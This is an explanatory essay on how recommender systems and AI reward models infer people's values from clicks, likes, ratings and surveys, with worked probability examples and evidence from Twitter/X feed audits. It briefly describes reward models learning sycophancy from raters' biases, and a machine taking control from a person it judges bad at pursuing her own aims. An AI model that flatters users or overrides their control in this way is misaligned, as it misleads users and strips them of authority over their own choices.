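# Inferring human values from different kinds of feedback, and when cheap signals mislead

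## What does feedback say about a person's values?

People show automated systems what they want, mostly without meaning to, when they click, like, scroll past, rate, answer surveys and pay. The companies behind social media feeds, online shops and AI assistants use records of this behavior to decide what to offer next. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study how well these records show what people value.

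Nora sees a post about a kitchen renovation on a social media app and clicks on it. She likes it because an old friend wrote it and would notice if she didn't. That evening, the app surveys her about the post, and she answers that she would rather not have seen it. Her click, like and survey answer give the platform conflicting evidence about whether she valued the post.

A *feedback channel* is one kind of observable response, such as a click, a like or a survey answer. The platform wants to know Nora's *latent value*, meaning what she cares about, which it has to infer because nobody can observe it directly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) borrows a definition of values from the design literature, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Nora probably values friendship in that sense, but probably not kitchens. The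 platform therefore has to infer whether she wanted this post from her response, and then infer what she cares about from the posts she wants. Her like is weak evidence that she wanted to read about kitchens, but it may be good evidence that she cares about her friend.

A common standard for deciding which response to believe is the *considered preference*, which is what a person would choose with adequate information, time and self-control. Philosophers and economists dispute whether that is the right standard. *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, uses a similar one when it recommends that platforms serve users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences. The brief also proposes an external check, under which a design is failing users by their own standards if meaningful numbers of them regret their time on the platform or report a loss of self-control.

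Inferring values from responses also requires an *observation model*, a rule for how likely each response is, given what the person values. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses a very simple one for its music service: listening to a song counts as positive, and skipping it, usually before the 30-second mark, counts as negative. Deezer calls such feedback noisy. Some of the noise comes from people who know that a system is tracking what they do. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that people click and skip on purpose to steer their feeds. The paper opens with a design student who skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys because she wants the app to offer something different. A rule like Deezer's would record her as disliking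 them.

### How recommender systems and AI assistants use feedback

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what a person sees in a feed, a shop or a streaming service. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe the usual sequence: the platform removes items that break its rules, picks out plausible candidates, gives each candidate a score, and then adjusts the order for things like variety. The scores lean heavily on *engagement*, the behaviour that a platform records as people use it, such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and viewing time. X (2026), the social network formerly known as Twitter, has published code for its main feed in which a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post. The system then computes

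score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of actionᵢ).

The fifteen actions include liking, replying and reposting, as well as blocking the author and reporting the post, which carry negative weights. The weights set how many likes a reply is worth, so they contain most of the judgement about what users want. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, X does not appear to have included the weights in what it put on GitHub.

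Platforms rely on engagement partly because, as Stray and colleagues note, they have many orders of magnitude more of it than survey data. Engagement also carries some information about what people value. Jonathan Stray argues, in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that someone who keeps returning to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. Still, several companies now try to make more use of their scarce survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one method. Each day the company asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from one to five, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It trains a small model to predict those answers from the behavioural predictions that its main system already makes. The predicted answers then become one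 more input to the ranking for all viewers, including the great majority whom Meta never surveyed.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from feedback by another route. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and paid raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Training calls for far more judgements than people can supply, so developers build a *reward model*, a model that learns from human feedback to score outputs, and use its scores to train the assistant. In a common version the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and developers fit those scores to the raters' choices by assuming that

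probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. This formula is also an observation model. It assumes that raters lean towards the answer they value more and otherwise err at random. If raters also lean towards answers that agree with them, the reward model will give higher scores to such answers, and the assistant may develop *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. When developers misread their raters, the mistake affects how the assistant writes, whereas a recommender system that misreads Nora only affects which of other people's posts she sees.

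### Four scales for sorting signals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts the data that recommender systems collect along four scales. One describes the user's state of mind, from impulsive to deliberative. The impulsive end is *automatic behaviour*, which people do quickly and with little deliberation. Another, from effortless to onerous, describes how much time, focus and how many steps an action takes. A third runs from preferences the platform infers from users' activity to preferences users state themselves. The last, from ambiguous to clear, describes how confidently anyone can interpret the signal. Commenting, for instance, is ambiguous because people comment both on things they like and on things they hate.

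The table gives the institute's placements for eight channels. A dash marks a scale on which the institute does not place that channel.

| Channel | Impulsive or deliberative | Effortless or onerous | Inferred or stated | Ambiguous or clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | – | Effortless | Inferred | Ambiguous |
| Like | Impulsive, if the user watched little of the video | Effortless | – | Ambiguous |
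| "Respect" or "insightful" button | – | Effortless | Stated | Clear |
| Long viewing time | Deliberative | Onerous | – | Ambiguous |
| Long comment | Deliberative | Onerous | – | Ambiguous |
| Purchase | – | – | Stated | Ambiguous |
| Survey answer | Deliberative | Onerous, if the survey is long | Stated | Clear |
| User control or setting | Deliberative | – | Stated | Clear |

Some of these placements are debatable. Economists would normally class a purchase as a revealed preference, but the institute lists it as a stated one, while also calling it ambiguous because people buy on impulse. Long viewing time counts as deliberative, although people can spend an evening watching short videos without much deliberation. Moehring and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem in a footnote about users who write long comments because they are impulsively ranting. The institute points out that the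 scales do tend to move together, since people are more likely to have thought about an action that takes a lot of time. The "respect" button is a useful exception because it takes one tap, as a "like" does, but its label makes the meaning of the tap more specific.

*Better Feeds* expects that relying more on deliberative, effortful, clear and stated signals would bring feeds closer to what users aspire to. It allows for impulsive or effortless signals where research shows that they predict better. The practical obstacle is that the preferred signals are scarce. The Knight-Georgetown Institute regards user controls as the most robust guide to long-term value on platforms that have them, but only a fraction of users ever use them.

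"Cheap" can mean two things here, and the four scales capture only one of them. A *cheap signal* is feedback that takes the giver almost no effort, money or thought, such as a click. *Cheap talk* is the economists' term for a message that takes the same time, effort and money to send whether it is true or false. A twenty-minute questionnaire is not a cheap signal, but it is often cheap talk, because Nora spends the same twenty minutes whichever boxes she ticks. If she buys a book on kitchens that she doesn't want, however, she loses the price of the book. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies when that kind of cost makes a message believable. Cheap talk can be honest, and most people have little reason to lie about a video. It becomes a worry when one answer is more flattering than another, or more useful to the person giving it.

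The surveys that platforms run inside their feeds can be cheap signals in both senses. For *Retentive Relevance*, a study from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected 76,263 answers to the question "Was this video worth your time?" People answered on a five-point scale and could skip the question. Each answer is an *explicit rating*, meaning a judgment that someone gives on request about how good or wanted something is. It is much clearer than a click and takes hardly more work.

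### What one like is worth

With an observation model in hand, the strength of a piece of feedback becomes a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that before seeing any response the platform thinks it equally likely that Nora values the post and that she doesn't. Suppose also that 60% of people who value an item like it, and that 40% of people who don't value it like it anyway, out of politeness or habit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two rates:

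1 × (0.60 / 0.40) = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. The like has moved the platform from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose Nora instead gives the post a careful high rating, which 90% of people who value an item give and 20% of people who don't. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, and the probability that she values the post rises to about 82%. The lack of a high rating is also stronger evidence than the lack of a like. If Nora could have liked the post and didn't, the probability falls only to 40%. If she rated it, but not highly, the probability falls to about 11%.

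The starting probability also matters. Most posts are not worth much to most people, so 10% might be a more sensible place for the platform to start. A like would then raise the probability to about 14%, and the careful rating would raise it to 33%, both still below 50%.

These rates are invented, but they can be compared with figures from a working system at Meta. The company checked its older rules for inferring a viewer's interests against what viewers said in surveys. When the rules marked a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The rules flagged 45.4% of the videos that did match, and they were right about 59.5% of videos overall. If all three figures describe the same set of answers, they imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests and that the rules also flagged about 31% of the videos that didn't. The ratio of 45 to 31 is roughly 1.45, close to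 the ratio for the invented like. A flag from those rules raised the probability of a match from 39% to 48%. For the model that Meta trained on survey answers, the ratio is about 2.6, and a flag raises the probability from 39% to 63%. Both ratios treat the survey answer as the truth, so they measure agreement with what viewers say, which may differ from what they value.

### Noise, bias and confounding

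Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose Nora likes four renovation posts, and we want to know whether she values renovation posts in general. Each like multiplies the odds that she does by 1.5, so four likes bring them to about 5 to 1, or 84%. That is slightly more than one careful rating achieves. Since likes are much easier to collect, a platform might conclude that it can do without careful ratings.

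The conclusion holds only if the errors in the four likes are independent. Suppose the same friend wrote all four posts, and Nora likes 95% of that friend's posts whether or not she values them. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the odds stay even however many likes she gives. If a platform kept using the 60% and 40% rates, its estimate would become more certain with each like, even though the likes provide no evidence about her values.

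A simple formula separates the two situations. Write each response as

response = v + b + e,

where v is how much Nora values this kind of post, b is a push that is the same every time, and e is an accident that differs from one occasion to the next, such as a slip of the thumb or a dull moment on a train. The e term is random noise. Over 100 responses the typical error in the average from this source shrinks to a tenth of its size in a single response, and over 10,000 responses to a hundredth. The b term is bias, and it does not shrink. The average settles ever more firmly on v + b.

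Bias in feedback has many sources. Stray and colleagues give viewing time as an example. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, a platform that treats viewing time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied its older users are. Likes can be biased too, because video makers ask their followers for them, believing that likes bring a larger audience. Surveys can be biased because the people who answer may differ from the people who skip. To correct for this, Bakhshi and colleagues estimated how likely each user was to respond, based on traits such as age, region and activity on the platform, and weighted the answers accordingly. This weighting can balance only recorded traits. If bored users skip the survey more often than contented users of the same age, region and activity, the results will still overstate satisfaction.

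Nora's friend is a case of *confounding*, in which a third factor influences the feedback and an observer mistakes the feedback for evidence of a value. Group identity is a more troublesome confounder than friendship because it can shift millions of responses in the same direction. People may approve of a post because it comes from their *own group* (people who share a salient identity with them, such as a party, nation or religion) and rate the same words lower when they come from an *out-group* (people who do not share it). A platform that has only the likes could mistake party loyalty for a considered view on taxes.

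When the platform knows who wrote each post, it can compare Nora's likes for her friend with her likes for strangers. This helps, but it can't fully separate interest from politeness. Raising v, her interest in her friend's posts, by one point and lowering b, her politeness toward the friend, by one point leaves the predicted responses exactly the same, however many likes the platform collects. The platform therefore needs an *anchor*, an outside assumption or measurement that fixes the zero point of an estimate the data alone leave open. It might assume that the friend's posts are, on average, no more interesting to Nora than anyone else's, or it might ask her to rate a batch of posts with the names removed. The assumption requires no new data but could easily be wrong, since people often choose friends who share their interests. If it is wrong, the platform would attribute some of her likes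 to politeness when she was glad to read the posts.

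## Can values be read off behaviour alone?

The platform could not distinguish Nora's interest in her friend's posts from her politeness, however many likes it collected. Economists faced a more general form of this problem long before social media. They usually start from *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. If Nora could have bought either a cookbook or a novel for the same price and chose the novel, then she preferred the novel.

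The idea that values can be read off behaviour came out of a long effort to free economics from claims about pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once explained decisions by how much pleasure people expected from each option. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should only rank options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to define preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. This definition is enough for many purposes. An economist predicting how a tax will affect coffee sales needs to know how much coffee people buy at different prices, not how much they enjoy it. Most economists did not go as far as Samuelson, however, and according to the encyclopedia, the psychological reading of preferences, as rankings in people's heads, now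 seems to dominate.

Revealed preference requires choices to be consistent. If Nora picks the novel when she could have the cookbook, she shouldn't pick the cookbook on another day when she could have the novel. But consistency doesn't show that a choice reflects a person's values. A smoker who buys a packet every morning and wishes every evening that she hadn't is consistent. To infer her values from her purchases, an observer must also assume that she knows her options and picks the one she thinks best. An economist can forecast cigarette sales without that assumption, but a company that wants its platform to serve users depends on it.

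### Choices with random errors

People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually allow for mistakes. In the standard noisy-choice model,

probability of choosing option i = exp(β × rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × rⱼ),

where rᵢ is the reward of option i, meaning how much the person values it, and β measures how reliably she picks better options over worse ones. With β at zero she chooses at random, and with a very large β she almost always takes the best option. For two options and a β of 1, this is the formula that developers use to fit reward models to raters' choices.

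Suppose Nora often chooses between a gardening video and a kitchen video, and picks gardening 73% of the time. The predicted share depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward between the two videos, and a share of 73% means that product is about 1. Very different combinations of β and reward difference give the same product, so they fit her choices equally well.

| β | Reward of gardening minus reward of kitchens | Predicted share for gardening | What it says about Nora |
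|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Clear preference for gardening, fairly careless choices |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | Milder preference for gardening, more careful choices |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | Preference for kitchens, and a tendency to pick what she likes less |

Watching her choose among more videos does not help. Suppose she also picks kitchens over cars 73% of the time. The model predicts she will pick gardening over cars about 88% of the time. If she does, that is some evidence for the model, but an observer who makes β negative and reverses her whole ranking predicts the same 88%.

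The difference between the first two rows is often harmless, because doubling β and halving every reward changes the units but not the ranking. It matters when a platform combines channels, because people may tap a like more carelessly than they answer a survey, so the platform needs a separate estimate of β for each channel. The negative β is always harmful, because a system that used it would fill Nora's feed with whatever she likes least.

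The model treats all of Nora's mistakes as random. This is a more common problem than a negative β, which nobody would seriously propose for her taste in videos. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that noisy choice explains human behaviour better than perfect rationality on several data sets, but breaks down when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If Nora puts off her tax return on 29 evenings out of 30, the model implies that she greatly values not filing it.

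### Why simple explanations do not settle it

Researchers have built models of particular human biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could work out the right model of human error from behaviour alone. They describe a person as having a *reward function*, which specifies how good each action is for her in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those rewards into actions and contains all her biases and lapses. They assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, which is more than any platform could know.

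Even a complete record of a person's behaviour rules out no reward function. For any set of rewards, some planner produces her actual behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply output that behaviour. Whatever a system does to serve her, there is therefore some reward function consistent with all her behaviour under which the system's shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

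Results of this kind are common in the theory of learning, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Unfortunately, some of the shortest explanations are useless:

- Nora values nothing, and her planner outputs these actions whatever the rewards are.
- Whatever Nora does is worth 1 to her, everything else is worth 0, and she chooses perfectly.
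- Whatever Nora does is worth −1 to her, everything else is worth 0, and she always chooses the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic one also has to include which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment the paper discusses, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation of their choices would need a separate figure for the size of the effect on each product.

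The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples and with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short. The paper's point about reversed values doesn't need the conjecture and seems to me more damaging. If we reverse every reward in the true explanation of Nora, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever the rewards favour, her predicted behaviour stays exactly the same. The program grows by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

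An appendix gives a more natural example. Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. Her call fits both aims, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. We could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but we would then rely on our own ideas about what sensible people do.

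Observation cannot supply the missing assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One is that β must be positive, which eliminates the third row of Nora's table. An observer could also assume that people are close to noisily rational in general, and then look for systematic departures. It could study people on tasks where it already knows their goal, and assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. Or it could treat a sincere "I wish I hadn't" as evidence of a mistake. Each of these serves the same purpose as the anchor in the case of Nora's friend, and each could be wrong.

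The obvious practical objection is that people infer values from behaviour all the time. We see someone run after a bus and conclude that she wants to catch it, and observers mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. I think the objection shows that inferring values isn't hopeless, because engineers can borrow those shared assumptions, but it doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough. It is also weakest where platforms most need help, because people disagree about questions such as whether an evening of short videos was a rest or a waste. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

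### An impulsive self and a reflective self

One well-developed set of extra assumptions treats the user as two selves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach.

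Their model applies this to a feed. After each item, there is a probability p that the item appeals to the impulsive self, which then takes the next one without thinking. The paper calls p the *moreishness* of the content. When the impulsive self is not interested, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Each item is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

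A visit therefore has two stages. While the reflective self is still interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. She then stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, because the impulsive self keeps going, and loses W on each. Adding the two stages gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows its own weakness. If the average net value is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

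Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model behaves.

| Content | p | q | Average items per visit | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

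In both the second and third rows, sessions grow from five items to eight. In one case the user is better off than before, and in the other she has lost more than half the value of her visit. A platform that sees only session length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, it will see sessions grow steadily until she suddenly quits. This happens even though the platform in this model has no profit motive and is trying to please her.

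Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose the value of an item rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. The user's net value then peaks when p is about 0.55, at around six items a visit. Session length peaks when p is about 0.9, at more than fourteen items, when her net value is back to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her net value only until p reaches about 0.55, after which sessions keep getting longer while net value falls.

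Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, in their model, maximizing engagement can fail the user for only two reasons. Either the most engaging content is more moreish than the content that would be best for her, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing her welfare.

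A platform needs other evidence to find out which kind of content it has. It could ask people how much they wanted to watch. If Nora wanted five videos and watched eight, the excess of three implies p/(1 − p) = 3, so p is 0.75. It could also suggest a break and see who leaves, since someone kept there only by their impulsive self is likely to go. Or it could count visitors as well as minutes, because longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. The paper acknowledges that these inferences depend on the designer's beliefs about how features such as breaks affect people, and that data alone can't supply those beliefs. The model also simplifies a great deal. For instance, it ignores habit formation and assumes that users can accurately estimate how much a visit will be worth to them.

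### The inversion problem

Three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague made the argument more general in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes predicting what someone will do from inferring the state of mind behind it. It gives the example of an imagined smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has kept it in check by buying only small bags. Because the bags disappear quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. Its predictions are excellent, but its owner eats far more Doritos than she wants to.

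The paper compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and working out an object's distance from that time requires the physics of sound in water. Inferring a mental state from behaviour similarly requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour. More data helps predict what people will do, but it cannot replace the theory.

Fatigue and bias, like temptation, can make behaviour a poor guide to values. Developers usually train systems that read X-rays on radiologists' past diagnoses, although they want the radiologists' best judgement. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working, so their systems learn from tired judgements as well as fresh ones.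 People's quick reactions can also favour their own group in ways they would reject on reflection.

The paper acknowledges that the tools for inversion barely exist, and it suggests starting with partial corrections. There is a precedent in search engines, where engineers improved rankings by allowing for the fact that people click on top results partly because of their position. Platforms could similarly compare more automatic responses, such as clicking on an article, with less automatic ones, such as reading it to the end, and look for content where the two diverge. They could also survey a small sample of users and learn how behaviour relates to the answers, roughly as Meta does with its ratings of Reels.

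Nobody can check an estimate of Nora's preferences against an independent measurement, which weakens the comparison with sonar. A crew can check its sonar by lowering a camera, and the search engineers had eye-tracking studies to show them where people looked. The authors concede in a footnote that we can never hope to measure true preferences, and they define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. So even a successful inversion would recover only preferences in that sense.

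### Which preferences should count?

Economists and philosophers disagree about that definition. One argument for relying on considered preferences is that people often choose under poor conditions. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who propose building recommender systems on the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, point out that people on social media choose among the options they happen to notice, often with little information and on impulse. Many users complain about outrage online and engage with it anyway. People also hold some values that they can't express through any action. Nora may care about living in a society that can argue calmly about politics, but nothing she could click on would express that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that few people think well-being consists in satisfying any preference whatever, though several philosophers defend more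 refined versions of the view.

Part of the case for relying on people's actual choices is that once economists separate what people choose from what is truly good for them, somebody has to decide what is truly good. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that this forces economists either to make paternalistic judgements or to find another measure of well-being, which may not be feasible. On the view they adopt, choices should guide us "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect some deeper objective. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* adds that theories about people's underlying objectives may rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives this objection considerable support.

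Favouring Nora's choice on a calm Sunday morning over her choice late on Tuesday night can be paternalistic, because the Sunday choice is not necessarily wiser. Bernheim and Rangel describe the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualize it too much from a distance. On Sunday, Nora may have forgotten how tired she is on Tuesdays and how much a silly video helps. Armstrong and Mindermann take the worry about paternalism to its extreme. Suppose a machine has inferred with high confidence what a person wants, and has also inferred that she is bad at getting it. Taking control away from her then gives a better result by the machine's own estimate.

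Conflicting choices are awkward for both sides, and Bernheim and Rangel note that such problems led the economist Robert Sugden to reject choice as a foundation for judging welfare. They propose a middle course, ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. This must hold across all the circumstances that might sway her without bearing on what is good for her, such as the time of the decision, the default setting or the way the options appear on a screen. If Nora picks a documentary over a quiz at every hour of the day, the documentary ranks higher. If she picks the documentary over short clips in the morning but the clips at night, neither ranks above the other.

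This rule can never rank options in a circle, as long as Nora always chooses something. Suppose it ranked the documentary above the clips, the clips above the quiz, and the quiz above the documentary. If she were offered all three, each would be ruled out by one of the others, and she couldn't choose any of them. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

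However, the rule may leave many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people's choices across every conceivable situation might be so inconsistent that they give almost no guidance. They therefore allow an analyst to discard some choices, such as those made when someone had confused or manipulated the chooser. Critics of paternalism may see this as a return to it, since someone must decide which choices to discard. But the analyst has to defend each exclusion and can't invent preferences that the person has never acted on.

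A feed has to rank its items, because something must appear at the top. Defenders of considered preferences can fairly reply that ranking by clicks is not neutral either. It favours what the user wants in the moment, and a platform that ranks this way is also making a decision about her. They can add that the platform needn't guess what she would want on reflection when it could ask her. Lazar and colleagues propose a system that would keep a description of her preferences in ordinary language, which she could read and correct.

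I find that the most convincing reply, because the charge of paternalism is much weaker when Nora sets the limits herself. But some difficulty remains. If she sets a limit on Sunday and can lift it with one tap on Tuesday night, she will often do so on impulse. If she can't lift it, the platform is enforcing one of her choices against another, and it needs a reason to trust the one she made on Sunday.

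## How well do clicks, likes and shares match what people say they want?

It would hardly matter whether a platform relied on Nora's clicks or her calmer judgement if the two usually agreed. Researchers can estimate how often they differ by asking people about the posts a platform has picked for them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most careful tests, which they report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalized feed, covering the screen so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected a chronological feed of the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the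 two sets in random order, and asked the participant about every tweet. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

Participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

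The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it reflects people's fairly deliberate choices about whom to follow. If we judged the feeds by behaviour alone, we would clearly prefer the personalized one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the personalized feed.

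### What Twitter users said about their feeds

When Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted, the advantage nearly vanished. For political tweets it reversed.

| Tweets | Wanted, personalized feed | Wanted, chronological feed | Unwanted, personalized feed | Unwanted, chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| Political | 56% | 60% | 22% | 16% |
| Non-political (estimate) | 68% | 64% | 10% | 12% |

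The paper doesn't report separate figures for non-political tweets, so the last row is an estimate. It assumes that 25% of the tweets in each feed were political, which fits the paper's other averages. Using 20% or 30% instead changes the "wanted" figures by less than a point. On this estimate, Twitter's ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed for non-political tweets and worse by about the same amount for political ones.

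The paper states its main results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. Twitter's ranking raised the score for wanting the tweets by 0.06 standard deviations overall and lowered it by 0.18 for political tweets. Both differences are small. The effects on tone were larger:

- Anger expressed by authors rose by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets, and by 0.75 among political ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would take a feed from the middle of the range to about the 68th percentile.
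- Anger felt by readers rose by 0.27, although their happiness also rose, by 0.12.
- Hostility towards the author's political opponents rose by 0.24. Among political tweets, 44% contained it in the personalized feed and 37% in the chronological one.
- Readers' feelings about their own political out-group fell by 0.17.

The data are consistent with engagement ranking giving people angry political tweets they don't want, but they compare whole feeds and don't match each person's clicks with her answers. Twitter may also have selected some tweets for reasons other than engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the personalized feeds, about 8% of the tweets there, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The technology newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the unwanted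 tweets may have appeared because of the boost rather than users' clicks and likes.

The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and people who answer questions about some twenty tweets in a row may get tired. Milli and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check. They also used GPT-4, a language model, to rate the tweets for anger, partisanship and hostility, and got similar results. There is no similar check on whether people wanted a tweet, because only they can say.

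### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers built a third feed for each participant from the tweets they had already collected. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and chose the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This part of the analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not registered it in advance.

People wanted far more of these tweets because the tweets were chosen using their own answers. The change in tone is more informative. Compared with the chronological feed, anger expressed by authors rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, versus 0.47 under Twitter's ranking. Hostility rose by 0.05 instead of 0.24, and readers' happiness rose by 0.44 instead of 0.12.

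However, the new feed was calmer than Twitter's mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political out-group. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards the out-group. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either group. A platform that asked people what they wanted might therefore show them more content they agree with. Agan and colleagues found the opposite on Facebook, for groups defined by race or religion.

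The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it. People might well have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Allowing for tweets that appeared in both feeds, the average participant rated about eighteen tweets and wanted about eleven, so there was more than one way to fill the ten places with tweets they wanted. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, people wanted the resulting feed just as much. Hostility fell to 0.25 standard deviations below the chronological feed, and the tilt towards the reader's own side disappeared.

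### Newer evidence from X

All of this describes Twitter's algorithm in early 2023. X released new ranking code in January 2026. The weights it published that August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

A more recent audit helps explain why replies matter so much. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, according to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026). The participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

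People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the correlation between their values and those of the posts that X's algorithm promoted was −0.15. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, and to reply to posts that conflicted with them. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but X gave them up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that maximum, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total weight if every other interaction had counted as one like.

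Suppose Nora writes an angry reply to a post that mocks refugees. Her reply is good evidence that she cares about refugees but poor evidence that she wants to see more such posts. A ranking formula that gives every predicted reply a positive weight will still move similar posts up her feed, because she is likely to reply to them too.

The study was observational, as Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* points out, so it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has largely accepted that explanation. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger). He said that X now boosts predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this has greatly reduced the problem.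 This is an insider's claim, and neither audit is recent enough to test it.

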